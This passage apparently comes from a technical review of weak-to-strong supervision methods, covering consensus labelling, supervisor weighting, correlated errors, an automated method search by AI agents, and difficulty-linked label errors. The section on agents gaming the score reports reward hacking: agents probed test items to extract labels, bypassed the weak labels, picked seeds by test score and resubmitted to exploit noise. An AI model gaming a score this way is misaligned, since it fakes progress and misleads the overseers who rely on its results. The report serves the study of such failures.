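Some newer work selects labels by agreement instead of looking for an invariant rule. *DC-W2S* (Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues, 2026) applied this to reasoning about how switching off one gene affects another. Its student, based on Qwen3-4B, learned to judge individual steps of an argument. The label for each step came from a majority vote among six sources. Three were Qwen3-32B judging the step under different prompts. The other three were smaller Qwen3 models that continued the reasoning from that step, to measure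 how often they reached the correct final answer.

The method then rates each label in two ways:

- Self-consensus is 1 minus the variance of the votes. With six votes, a unanimous label scores 1, a five-to-one split 0.86 and an even split 0.75.
- Neighbourhood consensus is the average self-consensus of the 20 most similar steps, so it measures whether the sources generally agree about steps of that kind.

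Chan and colleagues used the student to pick the best of eight answers and measured F1, a score that combines precision and recall. Training on all the sources gave an average of 68.5%, compared with 66.9% for a single source. On a cell line left out of training, a student trained on 100,000 examples chosen for a balanced mix of high and low consensus did slightly better than one trained on all 351,000 (about 64.5% against 64.0%). But when a different model wrote the candidate answers, the full set did better, scoring 70.6% against 68.4% and 69.7% for two selected sets. Selecting examples therefore reduced the number of labels needed more clearly than it improved the student.

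Labels with both kinds of consensus were the most useful. Training on them alone used about 62% of the step labels and scored close to 64% on the left-out cell line. Adding steps on which the sources disagreed, but for which they usually agreed about similar steps, improved the result further.

The experiment is only a loose test of weak supervision because one source was a model eight times larger than the student, and the sources had access to the correct final answers. All the sources belonged to the same model family, so they may have made some of the same mistakes. Selecting for agreement would keep those mistakes and treat them as especially reliable.

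### Which supervisors help the student most

Another option is to learn how much to trust each supervisor. In their 2025 paper on distribution shifts, Jeon and colleagues propose RAVEN, which learns a weight for each weak model while it trains the student. They report that more accurate models received higher weights.

That seems sensible, but the most accurate supervisor isn't always the most useful. *Accuracy Is Not Value* shows why for squared error and a linear student, a setting closely related to that of the misfit bound. Part of a supervisor's error lies in directions that the student can represent, and the student inherits it. The rest lies outside them, and training filters it out. When the student is the best fit to the labels within its representation,

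supervisor's error = inherited part + filtered part

student's error = floor + inherited part

The floor is the error the student would have even if it were trained on correct labels. Suppose one supervisor has an error of 0.10, all of which the student can represent, and another has an error of 0.30, of which the student can represent only 0.02. If the floor is 0.01, a student trained on the first supervisor's labels has an error of 0.11, and one trained on the second's has an error of 0.03.

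The errors a student inherits from different supervisors can also cancel. If one supervisor overrates long answers by 0.2 and another underrates them by 0.1, weighting the first by one third and the second by two thirds removes the length bias. A supervisor that would be a poor teacher alone may therefore still be worth adding.

A developer can't find the best weights from unlabelled data, however much there is. The difference between two supervisors' answers to an item equals the difference between their errors, so any error they share drops out. *Accuracy Is Not Value* describes two possible worlds where each supervisor makes the same predictions in both, but the truth is different. The best weight for the first supervisor is 5/8 in one world and 3/8 in the other.

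A set of trusted labels can determine how to weight the supervisors, and a small set may be enough. However large the student's representation is, the choice of weights depends on a number of unknown quantities that is at most one less than the number of supervisors. With five supervisors, the trusted labels have to determine at most four numbers.

The evidence so far comes from theory and synthetic experiments. In one constructed set of supervisors, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its usefulness to the student was 0.70 when errors were spread evenly over all directions, but 0.34 when they had more structure. It is not known whether real supervisors' errors have that kind of structure, and fine-tuning a whole language model is nonlinear.

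### Errors that all supervisors share

If every supervisor makes the same mistake, comparing them cannot reveal it. In the digit experiment, if colour had matched the label 85% of the time in both training environments, nothing in the training data would have led IRM to discard colour. Arjovsky and colleagues note that if people label inputs by a nearly deterministic process that is the same in every environment, the relation between input and label is invariant. A model that learns an invariant rule can therefore be learning to predict what people say.

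Partly shared errors also limit what a developer gains by adding supervisors. If each supervisor's error has variance σ² and any two have a correlation of ρ, the average of m supervisors has an error variance of

σ²·[ρ + (1 − ρ)/m]

With a correlation of 0.3, nine supervisors are worth about 2.6 independent ones, and even an unlimited number would be worth only 3.3.

Supervisors that are themselves AI models may share more errors as they improve. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* measures similarity with a score called CAPA, which corrects for the agreement that accuracy alone produces. With definite yes/no answers, the score is

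(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two models that are each 90% accurate and err independently should agree on 82% of items. If they agree on 90%, the score is 0.44, and each model shares half of its mistakes with the other. The full version of the score also uses the models' probabilities and, on questions with several options, counts different wrong answers as disagreement.

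By this measure, the mistakes of leading models in early 2025 became more similar as the models became more capable. This matters for weak-to-strong training because students gained more on tasks where they differed more from their supervisor. Across nine judges, models also gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after adjusting for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). A panel of similar models may therefore approve a student's answer because it contains an error they all make.

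Developers should therefore choose supervisors whose errors have different causes. This may matter more than the number of supervisors. In the stolen diamond example, a hundred people watching the same tampered footage would all report that the diamond is safe. One person checking a pressure sensor under the diamond would add more information than all of them, unless the thief had tampered with the sensor too.

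## An automated search for better training methods

There are many more ways to combine the interventions described so far than a research team has time to test. In an automated search that the AI company Anthropic published in April 2026, Wen and colleagues gave the testing to nine AI agents, all copies of the model Claude Opus 4.6.

### The search

Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat supervised Qwen3-4B-Base on three tasks: choosing the better of two chat replies, checking math solutions and checking programs. The agents searched on the chat task, using pairs of replies from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. The chat test set also included two benchmarks not used in training, RM-Bench and RewardBench 2. Wen and colleagues reserved math and code for later checks because agents found ways to solve those tasks without using the weak labels or the student's knowledge.

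The agents had no access to correct labels. They submitted predictions to a server, which returned a PGR score, and they could do this as often as they liked. They also shared findings and code with each other.

Two of the researchers had already spent seven days tuning four existing methods: training on all the weak labels, training only on the confident ones, eliciting the student's own answers without labels, and training the student to write critiques that help the supervisor. Their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days, which took 800 hours of combined agent time and cost about $18,000.

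Each agent started from a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as reweighting the data. Without these suggestions, the agents soon converged on similar ideas. In that case, according to Anthropic's summary, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), they reached almost three times the human result, which puts their PGR just under 0.7.

Wen and colleagues describe five of the methods in detail. These scored between 0.62 and 0.93, so the method that reached 0.97 is not among them.

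### A truth probe combined with order swaps

The method that scored 0.93 combines CCS with a reward for order-swap consistency. It repeats these steps for 16 random seeds:

1. Train a CCS probe on each layer of the student and keep the one with the lowest loss. Use the weak labels to decide which of its two groups means "yes".
2. Resample the training data to favour items on which the probe and the supervisor agree.
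3. Fine-tune the student for one pass on these items, showing the replies in both orders and using the supervisor's probabilities as targets.
4. Adjust the student further without any labels, rewarding answers that are confident and don't depend on the order.

At test time, the method averages each student's answers over the two orders, drops the highest and lowest 15% of the 16 students' log-odds, and averages the rest.

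In step 2, an item's weight is the larger of the two confidences if the probe and the supervisor agree. If they disagree, it is the smaller confidence multiplied by a small constant. With confidences of 0.8 and 0.7 and a constant of 0.1, the weight is 0.8 if they agree and 0.07 if they disagree. This filters out many errors if the probe and the supervisor err independently, but errors that both make stay in the data. With independent errors, a supervisor that is 70% accurate and a probe that is 75% accurate would agree on 60% of items, and 87.5% of those labels would be right.

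Step 4 uses an evolution strategy, which needs no gradients. It adds a random change to the student's LoRA weights, measures a fitness score, and then does the same with the opposite change. The weights move along the random direction by an amount proportional to the difference between the scores. If p is the student's probability that A beats B with A listed first, and p′ its probability that B beats A with B listed first, the fitness on one item is

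fitness = (1 − |p − (1 − p′)|) · |2p − 1|

averaged over 200 unlabelled training items. Suppose A is the better reply and B is the longer one:

| Student's behaviour | p | p′ | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Favours whichever reply comes first | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.16 |
| Favours the better reply | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.80 |
| Favours the longer reply | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.80 |

The fitness score heavily penalises position bias but doesn't separate good judgement from a preference for length. Step 4 therefore reinforces whatever order-independent preference the student has after step 3, much as the confidence loss does. The Alice experiments suggest that, with human supervisors, a CCS probe might instead find the student's prediction of what a person would say.

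Averaging 16 students usually improves accuracy by itself, so some of the 0.93 probably comes from the ensemble rather than from better training.

### Modelling when the supervisor errs

The posterior method, which scored 0.78, is the one compared earlier with a bias-only model.

The method first asks the student's base model to choose between the replies, using several prompt templates and showing the replies in both orders. Three templates, for example, would give six measurements of how strongly the model favours A. The method uses these measurements to derive a prior π, the probability that A is better before taking the weak label into account.

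The method then estimates two rates for each item: s, the probability that the supervisor picks A when A is better, and u, the probability that it picks A when B is better. Both depend on four features:

- the supervisor's confidence
- the base model's average preference between the replies
- how much that preference varies between prompts
- whether the base model and the supervisor agree

If the supervisor picks B, Bayes' rule gives

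P(A is better) = π(1 − s) / [π(1 − s) + (1 − π)(1 − u)]

Suppose the base model favours A with π = 0.7, and the features suggest a reliable label, with s = 0.85 and u = 0.15. The probability that A is better falls to

0.7 × 0.15 / (0.7 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.85) = 0.105 / 0.36 ≈ 29%

so the student trains mostly towards B. On another item with the same prior, the features might suggest an unreliable label, with s = 0.60 and u = 0.45. The probability then falls only to 63%, and the student still trains towards A. A KL anchor with one fixed strength can't make this distinction unless the supervisor also states different probabilities for the two items.

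The method sharpens confident posteriors and softens uncertain ones, then trains the student on the results. It uses the student's predictions as a better prior to re-estimate the error rates and the posteriors. It does this for two rounds.

The weak point is estimating s and u without correct labels. The method chooses the rates that make the weak labels most probable, but for any group of similar items the labels reveal only how often the supervisor picks A, which is πs + (1 − π)u. Suppose π is 0.7 and the supervisor picks A 58% of the time. Very different supervisors fit this equally well:

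| Supervisor | s | u | Probability that A is better when the supervisor picks B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly reliable | 0.70 | 0.30 | 50% |
| Uninformative | 0.58 | 0.58 | 70% |
| Worse than chance | 0.40 | 1.00 | 100% |

Comparing items with different priors would normally help to separate these cases. But in this method the error rates can also depend on the base model's average preference, so the method relies on its assumption that the rates follow a simple logistic formula. Im and Grigas found that this kind of strong assumption is necessary without clean labels. If the base model is confidently wrong on some topic, the method can treat the supervisor as unreliable there and discard its correct labels.

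### Favouring labels that are easy to learn

The other three methods select, order or soften the weak labels without trying to determine which are wrong.

Overlap density (0.75) keeps the half of the training data whose labels best fit the student's own representation. An item scores high if a probe can predict its label from the student's activations, its nearest neighbours have the same label, and it lies in a well-populated region. The method also favours items on which the supervisor is moderately confident, around 89%, on the theory that near-certain labels reflect shortcuts. EleutherAI had tried a simpler probe-based filter, which did not help.

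The confidence curriculum (0.68) trains for two epochs on the half of the labels the supervisor is surest of, then for three epochs on all the labels at half the learning rate. The order seems to matter, since training only on confident labels was one of the human-tuned baselines, none of which scored above 0.23. But the comparison is uneven, because the agents could also tune their settings against many more scores than the humans could.

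Learnability-based smoothing (0.62) first replaces the weak labels by splitting the data in two, training a model on each half and using each model to relabel the other half. During another training run, it records how much the loss on each item falls between the first and last time the model sees it. A small drop suggests noise rather than a pattern the model can learn, so the method moves the 40% of labels with the smallest drops towards 0.5. The smaller the drop, the further it moves the label. The student then trains on all the items.

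These methods should work well on scattered errors, which don't fit the student's representation and are slow to learn. But a probe can predict a preference for long answers, similar items share it, and a student may learn it quickly, as OpenAI's students did with errors on the longest prompts. Overlap density and learnability-based smoothing would therefore tend to keep such errors and treat them as more reliable than average. The curriculum would do the same if the supervisor were confident in its bias. So the three methods' scores are better evidence that the Qwen supervisor made many scattered errors than that the methods prevent imitation.

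### Transfer to other tasks and models

Wen and colleagues applied two of the chat methods to mathematics and code, changing their settings but not their components. Anthropic reports that the best method achieved a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, and that the code score was about twice the human baseline. The other method, which relied on the student's answers from before training, scored 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on code.

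Tuning the settings makes this a weaker test than it appears. If the researchers chose the settings that scored best on the new tasks, they were again using correct labels.

The 0.5-point gain on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model, was within the noise. Anthropic calls the method it tried there the agents' most effective. According to the technical write-up, though, it was the posterior method, so the trial doesn't show how the 0.97 method would do at that scale.

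The posterior formula shows why Wen and colleagues blame the base model's weak preferences. With the unreliable label from the earlier example, a prior of 0.70 was enough to overrule the supervisor, but a prior of 0.52 gives a posterior of 44%, so the student follows the label. As the prior approaches one half, the method loses its ability to overturn labels from any supervisor it estimates to be better than chance. The researchers had the base model answer with a single token. Letting it reason first might produce a stronger prior, but they did not try that.

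### How the agents gamed the score

Some agents raised their scores without improving how the student learns from weak labels. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks, and agents found new ones after each attempt to block them.

- On mathematics, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it could ignore the supervisor.
- On code, an agent grouped programs by the model that had written them and worked out which groups contained more correct ones. Others wrote and ran tests on the programs.
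- An agent could change its answer to one test item, leave the rest alone and see whether the score rose. This revealed the correct label. Agents did this for the five items they were least sure about.
- In an extreme case, an agent trained with many random seeds, kept the model with the highest test score and used it to train the next generation.

Anthropic reports that the researchers detected and disqualified hacks like these. Testing on different data from the same task would not have been enough, because high-scoring methods that relied on dataset patterns also did well on the out-of-distribution tests for mathematics and code. Limiting submissions helped only when the agents were allowed about ten over hundreds of hours. Under any practical limit, they rationed their attempts and found the same tricks.

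Even without deliberate cheating, unlimited submissions inflate the best score. If the PGR of identical methods had a standard deviation of 0.05 across runs, the best of 100 runs would score about 0.125 above average. A rise from 0.23 to 0.97 would need a standard deviation of about 0.3, so luck can't explain it. But luck could easily reorder the methods near the top.

### Follow-up work

No independent replication of the April result seems to have appeared. The closest successor, from an overlapping team, is *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). It used agents to reduce ten known failures, such as deception and sycophancy, without training on a weaker model's labels. It also added safeguards that the weak-to-strong study lacked. A monitor had to approve each method's code, and the agents never saw a separate benchmark or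 received scores from it. The top method for each failure still beat the untrained model on that benchmark.

Chen and colleagues found that when agents optimised for a single benchmark instead of several, the result did not generalise. This bears directly on the April design, in which the weak-to-strong agents searched on one task, although its test set drew on several datasets. Chen and colleagues also flagged 39 of 1,601 methods as cheating, and 26 of those involved resubmitting the same model in the hope of a lucky score. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes similar behaviour by agents run by another group, Arcadia Impact, including one that made more than ten consecutive submissions of nearly identical settings to exploit noise in the scores.

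Independent work on preference data gives another reason to doubt that a high PGR on one dataset will carry over to others. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained students on weak labels from one preference dataset and tested them on others. They did not test the agents' methods. Their own method, which keeps the student's activations near their pretrained values, gave the best or tied-best result in 41 of 60 comparisons. But a Qwen3-8B student trained this way on HelpSteer3, one of the datasets in the agents' search, beat its supervisor by 0.33 points on HelpSteer3 and scored 2.61 points below it on Anthropic's helpfulness data.

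Le and colleagues also report a PGR of 1,537.5% for the confidence loss on one safety dataset, where the supervisor and the ceiling must have been almost equally accurate.

### Choosing methods with a ground-truth score

The chat result shows that a combination of methods can recover nearly the whole gap on one testbed when the student already has a usable signal about the right answer. The code and Sonnet 4 results suggest what happens when that signal is weak or hard to extract.

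A PGR of 0.97 also limits how much a student can be imitating its supervisor, though less than it might seem. Suppose the supervisor scores 60% and the ceiling is 80%. A student with a PGR of 0.97 scores 79.4%. By the agreement formulas, it could still copy up to 51.5% of the supervisor's mistakes if it got everything else right. Distinguishing this student from one that copies far fewer mistakes requires measuring how often the student agrees with the supervisor when the supervisor is wrong.

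The larger difficulty is that the agents chose their methods by a score calculated from ground truth. Weak-to-strong training is meant for problems where the supervisor can't recognise the right answer, and nobody could calculate that score there. If the agents used held-out weak labels instead, they would search for the method that best imitates the supervisor. Human judgement of the agents' research is not a safe substitute either. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated research on tasks that are hard to supervise can contain systematic errors that nobody detects.

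A developer could use ground truth only during the search, finding a method on tasks with known answers and then applying it unchanged to tasks without them. Picking the best of 1,000 finished methods takes only about 10 bits of information, far less than a labelled dataset contains. This plan is reasonable, but it works only if the method transfers to those new tasks, and transfer has been uneven even between tasks where researchers could check the answers. A stricter test would freeze the method and its settings after the search, use them once to train a student on labels from people who hold a known misconception, and count how many of their mistakes the student copies.

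## When supervisor errors follow task difficulty

Supervisors make most of their mistakes on hard items, so whatever predicts their mistakes usually also predicts difficulty. This limits most of the interventions described so far, because the student may need the same information to answer well. For example, a doctor who misdiagnoses rare diseases tends to make mistakes when a patient has an unusual symptom, but that symptom may also be the best evidence for the right diagnosis.

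The link between error and difficulty also makes it hard to tell a student that always gives the true answer from one that gives the supervisor's answer on hard items. Both give the true answer on easy items, which are the only ones anyone can check, so even a very large trusted set of easy items can't be used to distinguish them. On the hard items, the student that defers to the supervisor fits the weak labels better.

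### A supervisor that is usually wrong on hard items

Suppose 80% of the items in a yes/no task are easy, and the supervisor labels 95% of them correctly. The other 20% are hard, and it labels only 40% of those correctly. Its overall accuracy is

0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 84%

A student that learns the most common label for each kind of item gets every easy item right and every hard item wrong, so it scores 80%. Averaging the labels this way removes the supervisor's occasional errors on easy items, but it raises the error rate on hard items from 60% to 100%, because it only helps where the supervisor is wrong less than half the time.

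| Student | Easy items | Hard items | Overall accuracy | Score on weak labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies every label | 95% | 40% | 84% | 100% |
| Learns the most common label | 100% | 0% | 80% | 88% |
| Truthful | 100% | 100% | 100% | 84% |

As in the earlier examples, the weak labels rank the truthful student last.

The example assumes that the student can tell hard items from easy ones. If it couldn't, but could still work out every answer, it would find a 16% error rate everywhere and learn the truth. A capable model is unlikely to have one ability without the other. Tasks with many possible answers tolerate more supervisor errors, because the correct answer can be the most common label even when the supervisor is right only 40% of the time, if the wrong answers are scattered.

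The link between error and difficulty affects the earlier methods in different ways:

- **Erasure:** Three quarters of this supervisor's errors are on hard items. Removing what predicts the errors therefore removes much of what marks difficulty, including evidence like the unusual symptom.
- **Error penalties:** If the student also struggles with hard items, its honest mistakes predict the supervisor's, even when the adversary knows the true answer. The student can then lower the penalty by making more mistakes on easy items.
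- **Bias-only models:** If "yes" and "no" labels are equally common at both levels, a model that sees only difficulty predicts nothing, so subtracting it changes nothing. A model that also sees evidence about the answer captures the truth on easy items, and the subtraction removes that too.
- **Withheld evidence:** The developer would have to hide difficulty, which is usually part of the question itself.

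### Keeping only confident labels

The usual fix is to train only on items that are easy or that the supervisor is sure about. In the example, dropping the hard items raises label accuracy from 84% to 95%. The student no longer learns wrong answers to hard items, but it has to answer those items using what it learned from easy ones.

Burns and colleagues tried a version of this, keeping only the 5% to 20% of items in each class on which the supervisor was most confident. In both language tasks and chess, the filter helped when the weak labels were only around 60% accurate, but not when they were 70% to 80% accurate. A likely reason is that discarding at least 80% of the data, including most of the hard items, hurt the student more than removing errors helped it. Poorly calibrated confidence is an unlikely reason, since the weak labels were typically well calibrated.

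Another of their experiments supports this explanation. They rated each item's difficulty by the smallest model that, along with every larger model, labelled it correctly. They trained students on correct labels for items below various difficulty cutoffs, using the same number of items each time. Accuracy generally rose as they allowed harder items, so training only on easy items can lower accuracy even when every label is right. Small students were an exception, because training on items beyond their ability lowered their accuracy. Large students often did well with easy items alone.

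The confidence curriculum from the automated search adds the less confident labels later in training, so the student then trains on the hard items and the supervisor's errors on them.

### From easy chess puzzles to hard ones

The website Lichess measures how hard chess puzzles are for people by treating each attempt as a game between the puzzle and the player and calculating an Elo rating for both. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned students on the correct first moves of easy puzzles, with rating cutoffs between 800 and 1300. They used 50,000 puzzles for each cutoff except the lowest, for which only 25,000 were available.

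Averaged over all test puzzles, the students were more accurate than they had been zero-shot (without fine-tuning). They often improved on puzzles rated 1500 or higher, too. But on puzzles rated 2000 or higher, they did no better than zero-shot, and sometimes slightly worse, even though every label was correct.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, reached a much more optimistic conclusion. They compared training on easy and hard items, both with correct labels, and measured accuracy on hard items only:

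supervision gap recovered = (trained on easy − zero-shot) / (trained on hard − zero-shot)

PGR starts from the supervisor's accuracy, whereas this measure starts from the student's own zero-shot accuracy.

The main student was Llama 2 70B, a pretrained model without chat training. The questions covered school science, high-school and college STEM subjects, general-knowledge trivia and school mathematics. Six human measures, such as school grade, expert rating and number of reasoning steps, determined which questions were hard. The student either had 8 or 10 solved examples in its prompt or was trained on 160.

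Easy examples in the prompt recovered between 70% and 100% of the gap on all six measures, and on the science and STEM questions they worked as well as hard examples. They recovered less as the difference in difficulty between the examples and the test questions grew. On college STEM questions, eighth-grade science examples recovered 74% of the gap and third-grade examples recovered 57%.

The percentage of the gap recovered can be misleading when the gap is small. For example, if zero-shot accuracy is 60% and training raises it to 64% with hard items and 63% with easy items, the easy items recover 75% of the 4-point gap but add only 3 points.

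Hase and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the STEM questions after mislabelling hard items twice as often as easy ones. Easy data gave better accuracy on college questions than hard data once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard ones were wrong. Systematic errors would probably strengthen the case for easy data, because a student can't average them out.

### Why the findings differ

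More recent evidence is closer to the chess result. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, rated difficulty by how models perform instead of asking people. They collected the results of more than 4,300 models on each of six datasets and estimated an ability θ for each model and a difficulty β for each item:

P(correct answer) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

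A model whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If its ability is 2 units higher, the chance is 88%.

The researchers sorted each dataset into ten equal bins by difficulty, then fine-tuned seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on one bin at a time. Training carried over best to neighbouring bins. As the gap in difficulty grew, the benefit shrank, and accuracy sometimes fell below the zero-shot level. Neither easy nor hard training data helped consistently across the whole range.

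The disagreement arises partly because people and models find different things hard. Kordi and colleagues found mostly weak correlations between their difficulty ratings and human measures. The strongest was 0.56, for answer length on one mathematics dataset, but the correlation for answer length was −0.28 on a broad set of exam questions. A question that people consider hard may therefore not be especially hard for the student. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because Llama 2 did worse on the items that Hase and colleagues classed as harder, whichever measure they used.

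The students also needed different things from training. Ten examples are unlikely to teach a model college physics, so Hase and colleagues suggest that easy examples draw out knowledge it already has. They found that trivially simple prompts in the right format did not have the same effect, so the examples did more than show the format. They could not rule out that the model had seen the test questions in pretraining. Kordi and colleagues used students that had already been instruction-tuned, which probably left less knowledge for easy examples to draw out. Hard chess puzzles probably also require calculation that easy ones don't.

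The amount of training may matter too. Training on tens of thousands of easy puzzles can teach a model habits that suit easy puzzles, whereas ten examples in a prompt don't change its weights. However, transfer can be poor even with little training data, since some of the bins Kordi and colleagues used held only about 76 to 130 items.

Easy data is therefore most promising when the student has already learned the answers to hard questions and only needs to learn what the task is. But experts could answer all the hard questions in these studies, so a student could also score well by imitating experts, as with the "expert" tag.

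### Learning when to trust the supervisor

A better filter might keep the correct labels on hard items instead of discarding all hard items. Uzunoğlu and colleagues tried to build one by training a small network, the trust function, to predict whether a weak label is correct. Its input is the supervisor's last-layer activations at the end of the supervisor's answer. The student then trains only on the labels with the highest trust scores.

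The trust function needs correct labels, but they can come from another dataset of the same type. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers trained it on one exam dataset and used it on five others. For mathematics, they trained it on the MATH dataset, used it to filter answers to the harder Omni-MATH problems, and tested the students on AIME competition problems. For chess, they trained and used it on separate sets of Lichess puzzles.

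These are some of the results, as percent accuracy. Within each row, the three training sets were the same size.

| Task and student | Supervisor | Student before training | Random weak labels | Trusted weak labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, Qwen3-14B | 52.6 | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
| AIME, Qwen3-4B | 4.3 | 10.9 | 19.6 | 22.0 | 22.9 |
| Chess, Qwen3-14B | 6.9 | 0.0 | 38.1 | 44.1 | 39.9 |
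| Chess, OLMo2-13B | 28.5 | 0.0 | 38.3 | 41.5 | 54.5 |

Trusted labels matched or beat correct ones in two of these rows and came close in a third, but random weak labels provided most of the improvement in all four. The untrained students were also far better than their supervisors at multiple choice and AIME, and the zeros in chess came largely from untrained models often failing to write a valid move. Much of the gain from any set of labels may therefore have come from learning the format.

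The filter also favoured easy puzzles. To see how much this contributed, Uzunoğlu and colleagues drew random puzzles with the same mix of difficulty ratings as the trusted ones, but with labels about as accurate as those of other random puzzles.

| Student | Random | Random, same difficulty as trusted | Trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 22.1 | 24.8 | 25.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.0 | 29.7 | 35.4 |
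| Qwen3-8B | 33.7 | 32.7 | 38.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 38.1 | 35.9 | 44.1 |

Easier puzzles account for most of the smallest student's gain and about a third of the next one's. They slightly hurt the two largest students, so for those two the filter must have contributed something other than easier puzzles. Correcting the 5% of trusted labels that differed from the official answers did not help any of the four students. Some of the differing moves were good alternatives, and two thirds of them led to a forced checkmate.

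These scores are averages over all the test puzzles, so they don't show how the students did on the hardest ones. The mathematics data is more worrying, because the trust function had mostly learned to avoid hard problems, and the answers it did trust on them were usually wrong. With the weakest supervisor, problems rated 4 or higher in difficulty made up 67% of the Omni-MATH pool but only 12% of the trusted answers. Only about 10 of the 51 trusted answers to these problems were right. With the two stronger supervisors, about 45% were right.

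Uzunoğlu and colleagues also describe a way to decide how many labels to keep, using a small set of correct labels from the target task. If n of these pass a given trust threshold and a share r of them are wrong, the true error rate is at most

r + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

with probability 1 − δ. In their chess test, a 10% limit on this bound kept about 16% of the puzzles. The guarantee applies to a single threshold chosen in advance. When they corrected for having compared 3,000 thresholds, none met the limit.

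A limit on the overall error rate also doesn't limit the error rate on hard items. Out of every 100 items in the worked example, a filter could keep all 80 easy ones and 8 of the 20 hard ones. About 9 of those 88 labels would be wrong, which meets a 10% limit, but 60% of the labels on the hard items would be wrong.

A more promising use of the filter is to improve the supervisor in stages. Each trained student labels puzzles for a larger one, and a better supervisor should have fewer kinds of puzzle that it gets wrong more than half the time. With trusted labels at every stage, this method raised Qwen3-14B's chess accuracy from 44.1% to 48.2%. Burns and colleagues had also found that a chain of intermediate models was their best method on chess.

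The trust function doesn't transfer between types of task. A function trained on one multiple-choice dataset had an ROC AUC of 0.92 on others, but one trained on chess scored only 0.56 on multiple choice, close to chance. The trust function therefore can't be trained on just any task that has correct labels.

### What a test has to control

A method can appear to detect errors when it only detects difficulty. In the worked example, suppose a filter ranks every easy item above every hard one and can't tell right labels from wrong ones within either group. Its ROC AUC for predicting whether a label is correct is

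(0.905 × 0.75) + ½ × (0.905 × 0.25 + 0.095 × 0.75) ≈ 0.83

because 90.5% of the correct labels are on easy items and 75% of the wrong ones are on hard items. The actual trust function also scored 0.83 on the Omni-MATH problems with its weakest supervisor. The match is a coincidence, but it shows that such a score doesn't require any ability to recognise errors.

The remedy is to balance right and wrong labels within each difficulty level. The supervisor's labels on 1,000 items would divide as follows:

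| Items | Right labels | Wrong labels | Balanced test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 760 | 40 | 40 right, 40 wrong |
| Hard | 80 | 120 | 80 right, 80 wrong |

The filter that uses only difficulty gets a score of 0.5 on the balanced set. Each group also needs equal numbers of true "yes" and true "no" answers. Otherwise, information about the supervisor's errors can reveal the answer, as in the flawed-code example.

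The same balancing could improve some of the methods themselves. Training an eraser or adversary on the balanced set would not push it to remove information about difficulty, because difficulty would no longer predict error.

Difficulty has to mean difficulty for the supervisor, because human and model ratings of difficulty correlate only weakly. Burns and colleagues made one label set with errors on the items the ceiling model was least sure about, but the ceiling model's uncertainty measures difficulty for the student. A closer test would keep the overall error rate fixed and vary the share of errors that fall on items the supervisor finds hard. It would then compare students on the hard items alone, with separate scores for those the supervisor got right and those it got wrong.

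All of this requires correct answers to hard questions, which researchers can get by choosing questions that experts can answer and the supervisor can't.
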